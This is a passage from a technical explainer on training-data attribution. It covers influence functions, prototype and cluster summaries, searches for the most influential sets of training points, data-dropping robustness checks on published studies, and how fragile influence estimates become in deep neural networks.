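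Negative weights are also a problem for readers. In the nine-point example, suppose every test point is at (1, 4), above the line. The test gradient is −2 and the gradient of a zero-valued point is +2, so a zero-valued point with a weight of −1 exactly reproduces the test gradient. That point would then stand in for test points that pull the model the opposite way. Any one of the nine points could reproduce the test gradient with a suitable weight, because the model has only one parameter. *On the Positivity and Magnitudes of Bayesian Quadrature Weights* (Karvonen, Kanagawa and Särkkä, 2018) shows that the weights are positive under certain conditions, one of which rules out kernels with negative values, such as the Fisher kernel. A summary chosen this way should at least show the sign of each weight.

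### Whether the method includes influence functions as a special case

Khanna and colleagues state that their method reduces to the influence functions of Koh and Liang when there is one test point and the method chooses one training point. For a set with a single member the objective is

zᵢ² / K(i, i)

Influence functions rank training points by zᵢ alone. Dividing by K(i, i), which is proportional to self-influence, gives the version of relative influence that Barshan and colleagues later derived by limiting the change in the model's losses. This ranking matches a ranking by the size of ordinary influence for every test point only if all training points have equal self-influence, and the self-influence of outliers differs from that of other points.

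In the worked case, (2, 0) has an influence of 2 and (0, 1) has an influence of 1, while the single-point objective gives both a score of 1. Khanna and colleagues also describe influence functions as finding the training point nearest to the test point under the Fisher kernel. This third criterion ranks (0, 1) first, because its squared distance from (1, 1) is 1, while that of (2, 0) is 2.

The mismatch partly helps someone building a summary. SBQ doesn't favour a mislabelled example just because its gradient is long, since a smaller weight cancels out the extra length. But SBQ shares a drawback with relative influence, which is that a point can score well even if it barely moves the model.

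The claimed equivalence has a second gap. It relies on a proof that, for models trained by maximum likelihood, the Hessian equals a product of first derivatives, so there is no need to compute second derivatives. The proof takes the gradient of the training loss to be zero at the trained parameters, then differentiates both sides. But the gradient is zero only at those parameters, and its rate of change there is the Hessian, which is not zero. Similarly, x² has a slope of zero at x = 0 but a second derivative of 2.

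The correct result is an old one. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, write it as

E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ] = E[−∇² log p]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a label, and E is an average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The equality holds for that average. With the training labels instead, the product of gradients approximates the Hessian only if the model describes the data correctly and the training set is large.

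The squared gradients are 36 for A, 9 each for P and Q, and 4 for each zero-valued point, so their average over the nine points is 78/9, or about 8.7. The Hessian is 25/9, or about 2.8. The two differ because half the squared error is the loss of a model whose labels scatter around the line with a variance of 1, and these labels scatter far more. If we drew new labels from the model, the expected average squared gradient would equal the Hessian.

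Much of the practical benefit remains after the correction. A program can sample labels from the model and compute F using only first derivatives. F equals the Hessian for logistic regression, whatever the labels are, but for neural networks it omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs.

### Which inputs can serve as the target

This method cannot choose a few points to stand in for the whole training set, because the training gradients average to zero once training ends. That makes ū zero, so every possible set scores zero. The total training loss failed as a target for the same reason.

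Khanna and colleagues avoid this by using test or validation points. Because the average training gradient is zero, the ū behind their summaries measures how the test set's average gradient differs from the training set's. If the two sets come from the same source and the model has not overfitted, much of that difference is due to chance. If a neural network has nearly memorised its training data, ū mostly reflects the test inputs that the network gets wrong, because those have the largest gradients.

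Test inputs can also cancel out, as they did in the earlier test set split between (1, 4) and (1, 0). Khanna and colleagues describe their objective as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the test set and the weighted training points. With the usual kernels, a small MMD means that two samples have similar distributions, but with a Fisher kernel it means only that their average gradients are similar.

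SBQ is better suited to explaining a group of related errors than to summarising everything a model does. Errors of one kind tend to have gradients that point the same way, so their average is large and worth reproducing.

### Tests on digits, spam and small training sets

Two of the three experiments by Khanna and colleagues are about errors. In the first, a neural network trained on MNIST correctly classified 98.9 per cent of the handwritten 4s and 9s in the test set. The researchers used the misclassified test images as the target and had SBQ choose 300 training images. They then removed the first 50, 100, 200 or all 300 of these and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose with up to 200 removals and fell at 300, probably because by then the list included useful images. Removing random images generally lowered accuracy. Removing the 50 worst-formed digits on the list, which the researchers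 picked by eye, helped about as much as removing the first 100.

The test set has about 2,000 4s and 9s, so an accuracy of 98.9 per cent means about 22 errors, and a difference of a few errors could be due to chance. The researchers also chose which training images to remove by looking at the same test errors they hoped to reduce, so a separate test set would have given a fairer measure of the improvement.

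In the second experiment, they kept 500 of 4,137 emails as a clean set and flipped a fifth of the labels in the rest. They used SBQ to look for training emails responsible for the classifier's mistakes on the clean set, and a simulated reviewer checked these in order and corrected any wrong labels. This fixed more flipped labels, and led to better test accuracy, than checking emails in order of self-influence or at random. But the self-influence ranking didn't use the classifier's mistakes on the clean set. Comparing SBQ with an ordinary influence ranking aimed at the same mistakes would have shown how much of the gain came from SBQ and how much from knowing the mistakes.

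The third experiment tested whether a small training set could replace a large one. The researchers trained logistic regressions on ChemReact, which has 26,733 chemicals labelled as reactive or not, and on 20,000 records from CovType, which concerns the kinds of trees in different places. They used SBQ to select training points with a validation set as the target, then trained new models on those points alone. For comparison, they trained models on random subsets and coresets of the same size. A coreset is a small subset, usually weighted, whose training loss is close to that of the full data for any model parameters. Models trained on SBQ's points gave higher probabilities to the correct test labels than models trained on random subsets or coresets at the range of sizes tested.

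This comparison is somewhat uneven because people build coresets to avoid training on the full data, while SBQ needs the fully trained model and a validation set before it can start. SBQ also stores the similarity of every pair of training points, which would be a trillion numbers for a million points, though Khanna and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several machines.

The theory doesn't fully explain the success either. CovType has 54 features, so a logistic regression has about 55 parameters, and 55 points with independent gradients can reproduce any ū exactly. Once those points are chosen, the objective cannot rise, so it gives no reason to prefer one further point to another. A training set of several hundred points exceeds this limit, although a list of ten is well below it.

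### Prototypes chosen without the model

Three of the four researchers had earlier built MMD-critic, which also picks a few examples to represent many. It chooses prototypes that together resemble the data, then adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. These are useful because a list of typical examples doesn't show what it leaves out. But MMD-critic summarises a data set rather than a model. Poché and colleagues note that most methods for choosing prototypes don't use the model at all.

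As a result, two models trained on the same data get the same prototypes, even if one diagnoses patients from their X-rays and the other from a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Poché and colleagues also describe choosing prototypes by their position in a model's internal representation, which would distinguish the two models. These prototypes would show which inputs each model treats alike, but not which training points caused it to do so.

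Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure similarity in a way closer to the Fisher kernel. They make many small random changes to a trained network's parameters, keeping the training loss low, and measure the covariance between the losses on different inputs. For very small changes, this covariance depends only on the inputs' gradients, as the Fisher kernel does, but computing it doesn't require inverting a matrix. This helps with neural networks, where the loss is so flat in many parameter directions that the Hessian has no inverse.

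For a network trained to do both addition and division with remainders, the similarities separated the inputs into two groups, one for each task, plus a small group of divisions with zero as the dividend. For a network trained on ImageNet, a map of 10,000 images placed animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables between them. Examples picked from each region of such a map could give an overview of what the network distinguishes, but the map doesn't measure how much any training image affected the model.

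### Grouping inputs by what influenced them

SBQ averages all the test inputs, so opposite effects on different inputs cancel. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, first divide the inputs into groups. They represent each test input by the influence of every training point on it, so two inputs count as similar if the training points that help or harm one do the same to the other. With a million training points, this would take a million numbers per input, so they shorten the representation to 100 numbers by rescaling the input's gradient with an approximate inverse Hessian, much as the Fisher kernel does with F. They then use k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the inputs into groups around their averages.

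For a group on which the model does badly, the method lists the training points that most increase the group's total loss. Wang and colleagues call these the group's opponents. One group of ImageNet errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its four strongest opponents came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, a thin dark line that the network may have confused with a snake. A list of influential images for the whole test set would be unlikely to reveal such a specific pattern.

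On a collection of news articles in four categories, nine groups with a combined accuracy of 3 per cent contained more than nine tenths of the classifier's 475 errors. That is less remarkable than it sounds. In the simplest version of the method, the similarity of two inputs is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

The first factor compares the two inputs' errors, which are the differences between their true labels, y and y′, and the predicted probabilities, p and p′. The second compares the model's internal representations of the inputs, x and x′. Two business articles that the model misclassified as world news therefore score highly on the first factor whatever their content. Errors cluster together partly because the method uses the true labels, which show which predictions are wrong. The groups it finds within the errors are more useful, such as 139 articles about technology companies, most of which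 are labelled "science/technology" but could just as well be business news.

Wang and colleagues also planted a fault by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups, while leaving the test X-rays clean. Each time, the worst group of test errors came from that age group, and about 80 per cent of the opponents of those errors were training images with the planted mark. However, every training image from that age group had the mark, so the opponents alone could not show whether the mark or something else about the age group caused the errors. The researchers acknowledge that a person still has to work out which feature of the opponents matters.

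The opponents are also only the top-ranked points, so they can be near-copies of one another. Since the groups have large average gradients, a natural combination would be to run SBQ on each group.

The same kind of grouping is possible without gradients. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data. For each input, it then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output given which training points were in its subset. The formula has one weight per training point, so the weights can serve as a description of the input. Inputs that depend on the same training points have similar weights, and the paper uses this to look for structure across a whole data set.

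### Grouping the training points

Another option is to cluster the training points, which requires no test inputs. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters a language model's training examples by their gradients to find the different problem-solving approaches mixed together in the data. *Clustered Influence Functions* also groups training points with similar gradients, but only to save computation.

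*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) comes closest to a global summary. Rosser took a language model fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, rescaled each pair's gradient for curvature, and set its length to 1. An algorithm then looked for 500 directions, or atoms, so that each gradient is approximately the sum of a few of them. The algorithm never averages all the gradients, so it doesn't matter that they sum to zero.

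Rosser checked each atom by measuring how closely the original gradients of its 20 strongest training examples aligned, with 1 meaning that they all point the same way. The five atoms that scored above 0.5 covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or vague mixtures. The atoms grouped examples by type of task rather than subject, so an arithmetic question about planets would presumably be grouped with other arithmetic.

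An atom can also be tested directly by moving the model's parameters along it and seeing what changes. Moving along an atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33 to 94 per cent, and moving the other way lowered it to zero. That atom had scored only 0.103 for gradient alignment, while the yes-or-no atom scored 0.647 but could raise its behaviour by only 12 percentage points. Gradient alignment is therefore not a reliable sign of which atoms affect behaviour most. Atoms also don't show how much their examples contributed to the finished model, because setting every gradient's length to 1 discards that information.

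Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, keep the lengths of the training points' estimated effects on the parameters. They cluster a set of points by these effects so that the clusters' contributions add up to the estimate for the whole set. In one experiment, they drew 100 random groups, each a tenth of the MNIST training data, split each group in two, and compared how the halves affected the loss on each of the ten digits. The two halves' effects were typically almost unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.03, and in one group they were opposite on several digits. A single total for each group would have hidden these differences.

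Totals by cluster would also help in the version of the nine-point example with 600 points at (1, 0), where the three top-ranked points made an almost flat line look steep. With three clusters, P and Q would form one, A another, and the 600 zero-valued points the third. The estimated effects of removal add up to −0.0655 for P and Q, −0.0128 for A and +0.0783 for the 600 points. The positive and negative totals balance, as they must at the end of training. A reader who saw one point from each cluster beside its total could tell that the 600 points keep the line almost flat.

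## Choosing the set whose removal changes the model most

The cluster totals in the last example were sums of single-point estimates. With 600 points at (1, 0), the estimates for P and Q added up to a fall in slope of 0.0655, close to the true fall of 0.0675 from removing both. In the original nine-point example, they added up to a fall of 0.24, far below the true fall of 0.857.

That true change is the joint effect of P and Q. Instead of building a list from single scores, some researchers search directly for the set with the largest joint effect. For a target quantity φ and a set size k, the most influential set is the set S of k training points that maximises

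φ(θ̂₋ₛ) − φ(θ̂)

where θ̂₋ₛ are the parameters after removing all of S and retraining. Such a set answers a specific question: on which few points does this result depend? The result might be the sign of a coefficient or the size of a fairness gap. The researcher also has to choose a direction, because the points that hold a slope up are not the ones that hold it down.

Trying every set is infeasible here, as it was for DIVINE. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking all 17 trillion sets of ten points from a dataset of 100 would take roughly 200 days at one microsecond per set.

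### The exact effect of removing a set

For least-squares regression, there is at least no need to refit the model for each set. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a compact formula for the change in the coefficients:

θ̂ − θ̂₋ₛ = (Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢeᵢ

The sum over i covers the points in S, and the sum over j covers the points that stay. As before, eᵢ is point i's error under the original model.

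The formula follows from the fact that the points' pulls on the coefficients, xᵢeᵢ, sum to zero at the end of training. Removing S therefore leaves an imbalance equal in size to S's total pull. Because the squared-error loss is quadratic in the coefficients, dividing this imbalance by the curvature of the loss on the remaining data gives the exact step to the new minimum. The influence function divides by the curvature of the loss on the full data instead.

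For a line through the origin, removing a set of points lowers the slope by the sum of xe across the removed points, divided by the sum of x² across the remaining ones.

| Points removed | Pull removed | Curvature left | Sum of estimated single effects | Sum of exact single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and P | 9 | 15 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| P and Q | 6 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

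A and P come first on both sums, so correcting each score for leverage doesn't help. Removing P and Q moves the line most because together they supply 18 of the 25 units of curvature. With only 7 units left, a smaller pull moves it further.

### Amplification, masking and cancellation

Hu and colleagues use the term amplification for a joint effect that substantially exceeds the sum of the single effects. It is easiest to calculate for identical points. If a data set contains c copies of a point with leverage h, removing them all has

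c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. P and Q have a leverage of 0.36 each, so removing both has about 4.6 times the effect of removing either. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, because the copies are then close to being the only data that determine some coefficient.

The same arithmetic explains masking, in which a point looks unimportant on its own because other points hide its effect. If only P or Q is removed, the other still keeps the line up. A ranking of single points therefore puts both below A, even though removing them together has a larger effect than removing any other pair.

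In the opposite case, cancellation, removing either of two points alone lowers the slope, but removing both lowers it by less than removing just one of them. This can happen when the line has an intercept, but not when it must pass through the origin. Fitting a line with an intercept to the points (0, 0), (1, 28), (3, 26) and (4, 26) gives a slope of 5.

| Points removed | New slope | Fall in slope |
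|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.71 | 5.71 |
| (3, 26) | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| (4, 26) | 7.29 | −2.29 |
| (0, 0) and (3, 26) | −0.67 | 5.67 |
| (0, 0) and (4, 26) | −1.00 | 6.00 |

Only (0, 0) and (3, 26) lower the slope when removed alone, so a ranking would pick those two. But (3, 26) lies slightly above the original line and slightly below the line fitted without (0, 0), so it pulls the line up before (0, 0) is removed and down afterward. The best pair contains (4, 26), which seems the worst choice because removing it alone makes the line steeper.

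### Refitting after each removal

Hu and colleagues prove that such failures extend beyond unusual examples. They consider regressions in which all but two points lie exactly on a line, with a prediction as the target. They rank points by the exact effect of removing each one, so errors in influence functions can't cause the failures. If the data contain several copies of each stray point, and one kind has higher leverage than the other, then for some distances from the line the top-ranked points are not the most influential set. Cancellation can make the ranking fail even for a set of two whenever the stray points have nonzero cross-leverage, which means that changing the label of one moves the fitted line at the other. Ranking is guaranteed to work when every cross-leverage is zero, but this is rarely true of real data.

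An improved method, adaptive greedy selection, removes the most influential point, refits the model to the remaining points, rescores them, and repeats until the set has k members. In the four-point example, it removes (0, 0), refits, and then correctly removes (4, 26). Hu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single point belongs to that pair.

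They compared adaptive selection with ordinary ranking on three tasks: a regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on a table of simulated waveforms, and a small neural network trained on MNIST. Training the same network twice gives different results, so for MNIST they averaged over five networks. For each test input, they used each method to choose training points to remove, then retrained to measure the joint effect. Adaptive selection had the larger average effect at every set size on all three tasks, and it also had the larger effect for more of the test inputs. The targets were single predictions, so these experiments only indirectly support using adaptive selection for whole-model targets.

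Greedy selection fails on the nine-point example. It removes A first, because that lowers the slope by 0.25, more than any other single removal. After refitting, it removes P, which lowers the slope by a further 0.35, from 1.75 to 1.4. The total fall is 0.6, the same as from removing the top two points in the original ranking. Removing P and Q would have lowered the slope by 0.857, to 1.143, but greedy selection can't put A back. Hu and colleagues prove that it fails for the same reason in their amplification setting.

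With k = 3 the method again finds the best set, since removing A, P and Q flattens the line completely. The best sets of one, two and three points are {A}, {P, Q} and {A, P, Q}. Because the best pair doesn't include A, no method that builds a set by adding one point at a time can find the best set at all three sizes.

The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply here either, because it requires diminishing returns. Removing Q from the full data lowers the slope by 0.19, but removing it after P lowers the slope by 0.67.

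### Comparing groups is easier than finding the worst one

Adding up influence scores works better when the groups have already been chosen. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five data sets and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they grouped points that had something in common, such as similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test loss. The summed scores usually understated the true effects, often by a lot, but the order of the groups was nearly right, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

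This helps someone comparing data sources. In one case study, Koh and colleagues scored the examples that different crowdworkers had written for a language task. A worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples they had contributed.

A good overall ranking can still have the wrong group at the top. In the nine-point example, summed scores rank the five kinds of pair correctly except that they swap the top two. Searching for the most influential set means looking for the extreme cases, where the sums are least reliable. Koh and colleagues also construct counterexamples showing that the correlation need not hold in general, and they leave open why it was so strong in real data.

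They obtained much better estimates from a one-step Newton approximation, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data instead of all the data. For squared error, this is the exact formula given earlier. For logistic regression it is approximate, but it was accurate on most of their data sets. It needs a new matrix inverse for every group, which is feasible for a few groups but not for a search through trillions of them.

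A cheaper correction is to extend the influence function by one more term. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive a second-order estimate that includes interactions between the points in a group. For the line through the origin, write W for the total pull of the removed points and C for their total curvature. The exact fall in slope is then an infinite sum:

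(W/25) [1 + C/25 + (C/25)² + …]

The ordinary influence estimate keeps only the 1 in the brackets, and the second-order estimate also keeps the next term. This raises the estimate for A and P from 0.36 to 0.50, and for P and Q from 0.24 to 0.41. Both estimates are closer to the true values, but A and P still rank first. The order changes only after two more terms, because P and Q supply so much of the curvature that their sum converges slowly.

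When half the training data was removed from a logistic regression on MNIST, the correlation with the true effects was over 55 per cent higher for the second-order estimates than for the first-order ones. Basu and colleagues found that neither kind of estimate was good for deep neural networks.

### How few observations can overturn a study

Economists have applied the simplest version of this search to published research. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask whether removing a small fraction of a study's observations could reverse its conclusion. They rank the observations by influence score and add up the scores from the top until the total is large enough to reverse the result. Then they remove those observations and rerun the analysis once.

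The rerun makes the method more trustworthy than the sums alone. If the conclusion changes, the rerun shows that removing a set of that size can change it, though a smaller set might too. If the conclusion doesn't change, the approximation may have picked the wrong observations.

Broderick and colleagues examined seven randomised trials of microcredit, which tested whether wider access to small loans raised the profits of household businesses. Rerunning the analyses confirmed every sign change in this table.

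| Trial | Estimated effect on profit (standard error) | Observations removed to flip the sign | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 1.17% |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 0.03% |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 0.09% |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 0.01% |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 1.66% |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 0.20% |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 0.81% |

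The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households. Removing one of them changed the estimated effect from −4.5 to 0.4. Removing 15 changed it to 7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, which would normally count as strong evidence that microcredit raises profits. (It shouldn't count as such here, because ordinary significance calculations don't allow for somebody having picked the 15 households to produce the result.)

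None of the seven original estimates was statistically significant, which makes their changes of sign less surprising. But significant results can be fragile too. In Oregon, a lottery gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and a well-known study found that winning improved several measures of health, with most p-values well below 0.01. For most of these measures, Broderick and colleagues could produce a significant result in the opposite direction by removing less than 1 per cent of a sample of over 20,000 people.

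Removing a small fraction of the data can reverse a conclusion even when the standard error is small, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of removing the most influential 1 per cent does not. Broderick and colleagues divide the size of the change needed to reverse a conclusion by a measure of noise, which is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the sample size. According to the first-order estimate, removing a fraction α of the data can reverse the conclusion only if this ratio is at most √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1 when α is 1 per cent. With 10,000 observations, a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to an estimate ten standard errors from zero. How close a study comes to this limit depends on how unevenly influence is spread across the data.

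A result can also be fragile when the data contain no errors or outliers. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions in which the model was exactly right and every variable followed a bell curve, and some were still fragile because the effect was small compared with the noise. They also reanalysed a study of cash transfers in Mexico whose authors had already excluded households with very high consumption. Removing three more households made some of the effects on non-poor households statistically insignificant.

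### When the approximations miss a fragile result

The more serious mistake is to declare a fragile result robust. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for regressions in which removing less than 1 per cent of the data flips the sign of a coefficient, then checked whether various methods found such a set.

In one artificial example, 1,000 points followed a downward slope of about −1, and a single outlier a million units away along both axes pulled the fitted slope up to nearly 1. The outlier's influence score was still tiny because the line passed almost exactly through it, leaving almost no error. The first-order method therefore chose to remove an ordinary point instead. Ranking points by the exact effect of removing each one worked here, but it failed when the researchers replaced the outlier with a distant cluster of ten points. The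 ten points masked one another, so the ranking returned a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones.

Similar failures occurred in real data. In a regression relating the activity of two genes across 65,539 measurements from the mouse brain, removing 172 points reversed the sign of the slope. Neither kind of ranking found such a set, even with 656 removals allowed. In a sample of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, the positive relationship between pool size and price depended on three houses, and both kinds of ranking missed this too.

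Adaptive greedy selection with exact single effects passed every test. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 inputs, it took about 75 seconds, while the rankings took well under a second. Huang and colleagues could make it fail only by designing data for that purpose.

This is a better record than the nine-point example would suggest, partly because the researchers had the easier task of finding out whether some small set could flip a sign. A set that isn't quite the best may still do that. The difference between the best set and a nearly best one matters more for an explanation, because the reader sees the points themselves.

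### Finding the exact set

Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast, exact method for targets like the slope of a line through the origin. It finds the set of k points with the largest W/G, where W is again the total pull of the removed points and G is the curvature left after their removal. This is hard because each point affects both W and G, so its value depends on which other points are in the set.

They solve this with Dinkelbach's method, a 1967 technique for maximising fractions. It starts from a guess η at the largest possible ratio, and asks whether any set can beat it. A set has a ratio above η exactly when W − ηG is positive. If wᵢ = xᵢeᵢ is a point's pull, cᵢ = xᵢ² its curvature and T the total curvature of the data, then

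W − ηG = Σ (wᵢ + ηcᵢ) − ηT

with the sum taken over the points in the set. The last term is the same for every set. The rest is a plain sum of separate scores, so the best set for a given η consists of the k points with the highest wᵢ + ηcᵢ. The multiplier η acts as a price for curvature: the further the removals can move the line, the more it is worth to remove a point that holds the line in place.

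The method calculates the ratio for the chosen set, uses it as the next guess, and repeats this until the set stops changing. For the nine points with k = 2, it goes as follows:

| Multiplier η | Score of A | Score of P or Q | Score of a zero-valued point | Points selected | Ratio W/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | −2 | A and P | 9/15 = 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 8.4 | −1.4 | P and Q | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 |
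| 0.857 | 6.86 | 10.71 | −1.14 | P and Q | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 |

With a multiplier of 0, the method reproduces the ordinary influence ranking. At 0.6, it picks P and Q because their high curvature outweighs A's stronger pull. At 0.857, it picks the same pair again and stops. The largest value of W − ηG is now exactly zero, which proves that no other pair has a higher ratio. Unlike greedy selection, the method picks a whole new set each time, so it can drop A after choosing it.

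Konrad and Kuschnig checked the method against exhaustive search on small simulated data sets, with more than 10,000 runs for each design, and it always found the best set. The method took less than 200 milliseconds to find the most influential 100,000 points out of a million. Greedy selection, their benchmark, needed about that long to choose 50 points out of 10,000. Across all the sizes they timed, the method typically needed three rounds and never more than six.

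They then returned to the seven microcredit trials. Removing one observation flips the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, as Broderick and colleagues had found, and removing at most 15 flips it in every trial. The earlier approximation had required removing 16 in the Mongolia trial.

In the Mongolian trial, when the goal was to raise the estimated effect, greedy selection came close to the best possible change, even though its sets increasingly differed from the exact ones. When the goal was to lower the estimate, the best set changed abruptly at one size. Greedy selection could not undo its earlier choices, so it fell further behind as the sets grew. Such lasting failures were unusual. In most of the other data sets, greedy selection closely matched the change from the exact sets but often chose different observations. That difference may not matter to a statistician checking robustness,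 but it should matter to someone who wants to inspect the responsible points.

The method only works when the joint effect is a fraction of this kind and the target is a single number. For regressions with several inputs, Konrad and Kuschnig first use the other inputs to predict the outcome and the input of interest, subtract those predictions, and then analyse what remains as a regression with one input. They do not repeat this adjustment after removing points, so the answer is exact for the adjusted data but not necessarily for a complete refit.

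The four-point example, where the only preparation is to subtract the averages of x and y, exaggerates the difference between the fraction and a complete refit. Removing (0, 0) lowers the slope by 3.33 according to the fraction, but by 5.71 according to the refit. Removing a few observations from thousands will usually change the averages much less. Neural networks have no such fraction, so for them the choice is still between approximate scores and repeated retraining.

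### Testing whether a set has too much influence

Every data set has a most influential set, and its influence will look large because the set was chosen for having the largest. Konrad and Kuschnig's earlier paper gives a test of whether that influence is larger than chance would produce. The test uses extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random quantities behaves.

They prove that, as the sample grows, the largest joint effect follows one of two known distributions. If the set has a fixed size and the inputs or errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the effect follows a Fréchet distribution, and very large effects are a real possibility. If the tails are light, or if the set grows slowly with the sample, the effect follows a Gumbel distribution, and very large effects are very rare.

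To apply the test, an analyst holds out the suspicious set and divides the remaining data into blocks. The analyst then finds the largest joint effect in each block, fits the appropriate distribution to these maxima, and calculates how often an effect as large as the observed one would occur by chance.

One application of the test was to a disputed finding that rugged terrain goes with lower incomes in most of the world but seems to help in Africa. The Seychelles, a small island nation, had far more influence on this finding than chance would explain (p < 0.001). In the Boston house price data, removing six of 506 observations shrank the estimated effect of crime by two thirds, which was also more than chance would explain.

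A sign change was a poor guide to whether influence was excessive. In data on about 20,800 law students, removing 77 students changed one coefficient for race from −0.041 to 0.112, but the test did not show this influence to be excessive. Removing a different set of 17 moved the coefficient only to −0.022, yet this influence was excessive, with a p-value of 0.019. A coefficient close to zero changes sign easily, and removing 77 carefully chosen students ought to move it a long way.

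The test is limited to linear regression and assumes that the inputs and the errors are independent. It also relies on greedy selection to find the maximum in each block. When greedy selection misses the maximum, the test underestimates how much influence is normal and may classify an ordinary set's influence as excessive.

When a set fails the test, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend investigating it before considering whether to delete it. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, leaving out one bird changed the relationship between head and leg length from nearly zero to clearly positive. That bird's two measurements would look normal if they were switched, so someone may have swapped them by mistake. The Seychelles data may be correct, in which case the problem is that the regression treats a tiny island nation like any other country.

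### Fragile results and typical behaviour

A most influential set shows the points whose removal could undo a result, not what the model usually does or where most of its behaviour came from. The set also isn't chosen for variety. P and Q matter here because they are a pair, whereas a method that rewards diversity would try to avoid showing both because they are identical.

The version of the example with 600 points at (1, 0) shows the difference between fragility and typical behaviour. Of all sets of three points, removing A, P and Q lowers the slope most, to exactly zero, so the line rises only because of those three points. Removing any three of the 600 raises the slope most, but only by 0.0004, and no small set is responsible for the line being nearly flat.

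For this reason, a single list is less informative than a graph of the largest possible change against the number of points removed, drawn once for each direction. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting both curves. A steep drop at the start means that the result depends on a few points, which are worth showing to a reader. A gradual curve means that the influence is spread out. In one of their examples, a regression predicted how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the prediction for two nearly identical headlines from 0.81 to above 1 required removing 2,545 of the 5,749 training pairs, so a list of the ten most influential pairs would have explained very little about that prediction.

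## Whether retraining would select the same points

Fitting a least-squares line to the nine points always gives the same slope and the same most influential pair. But two neural networks trained on the same data usually end up with different parameters, because each starts from random values and sees the examples in a random order. Their lists of the ten most influential points may therefore differ, and a global summary that changes this easily is of little use. Both lists may also differ from what someone would find by actually removing points and retraining.

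### What goes wrong in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, but a network with more parameters than training points typically has many. For an example with a single minimum, suppose a model predicts y = ax₁ + bx₂ and has two training points, one with inputs (1, 1) and label 4, the other with inputs (1, 0) and label 3. Only a = 3 and b = 1 fit both.

If we remove the second point, any a and b that add up to 4 will fit the first. Gradient descent, the usual training method, ends at whichever of these solutions is closest to where it starts. Retraining from the trained values (3, 1) leaves them unchanged, retraining from (0, 0) gives (2, 2), and retraining from (0, 2) gives (1, 3). So removing the point lowers a by 0, 1 or 2, depending on where retraining starts. The influence formula gives a change of 0, because the model fits both points exactly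 and their gradients are zero.

Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If someone then removes a training point and continues training, much of the change in the model comes from the extra training rather than the missing point. The Hessian may also have no inverse where training stopped. The loss may curve downwards in some directions, and in those directions the influence formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

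The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This amounts to penalising movement away from the trained parameters. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 100, removing the point with gradient (1, 0) moved the parameters by 1, and removing the point with gradient (0, 20) moved them by 0.2. With λ = 10 the movements are 0.09 and 0.18, so the second point ranks higher.

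### Early comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang reported good influence estimates for one small network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. They removed training points one at a time, continued training from the original parameters, and compared the actual changes in a test input's loss with the estimates. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

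On a small data set of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 for one trained without it. The table gives results for image classifiers trained with weight decay. Each figure covers the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on the test image the network got most wrong.

| Network, from smallest to deepest | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
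|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

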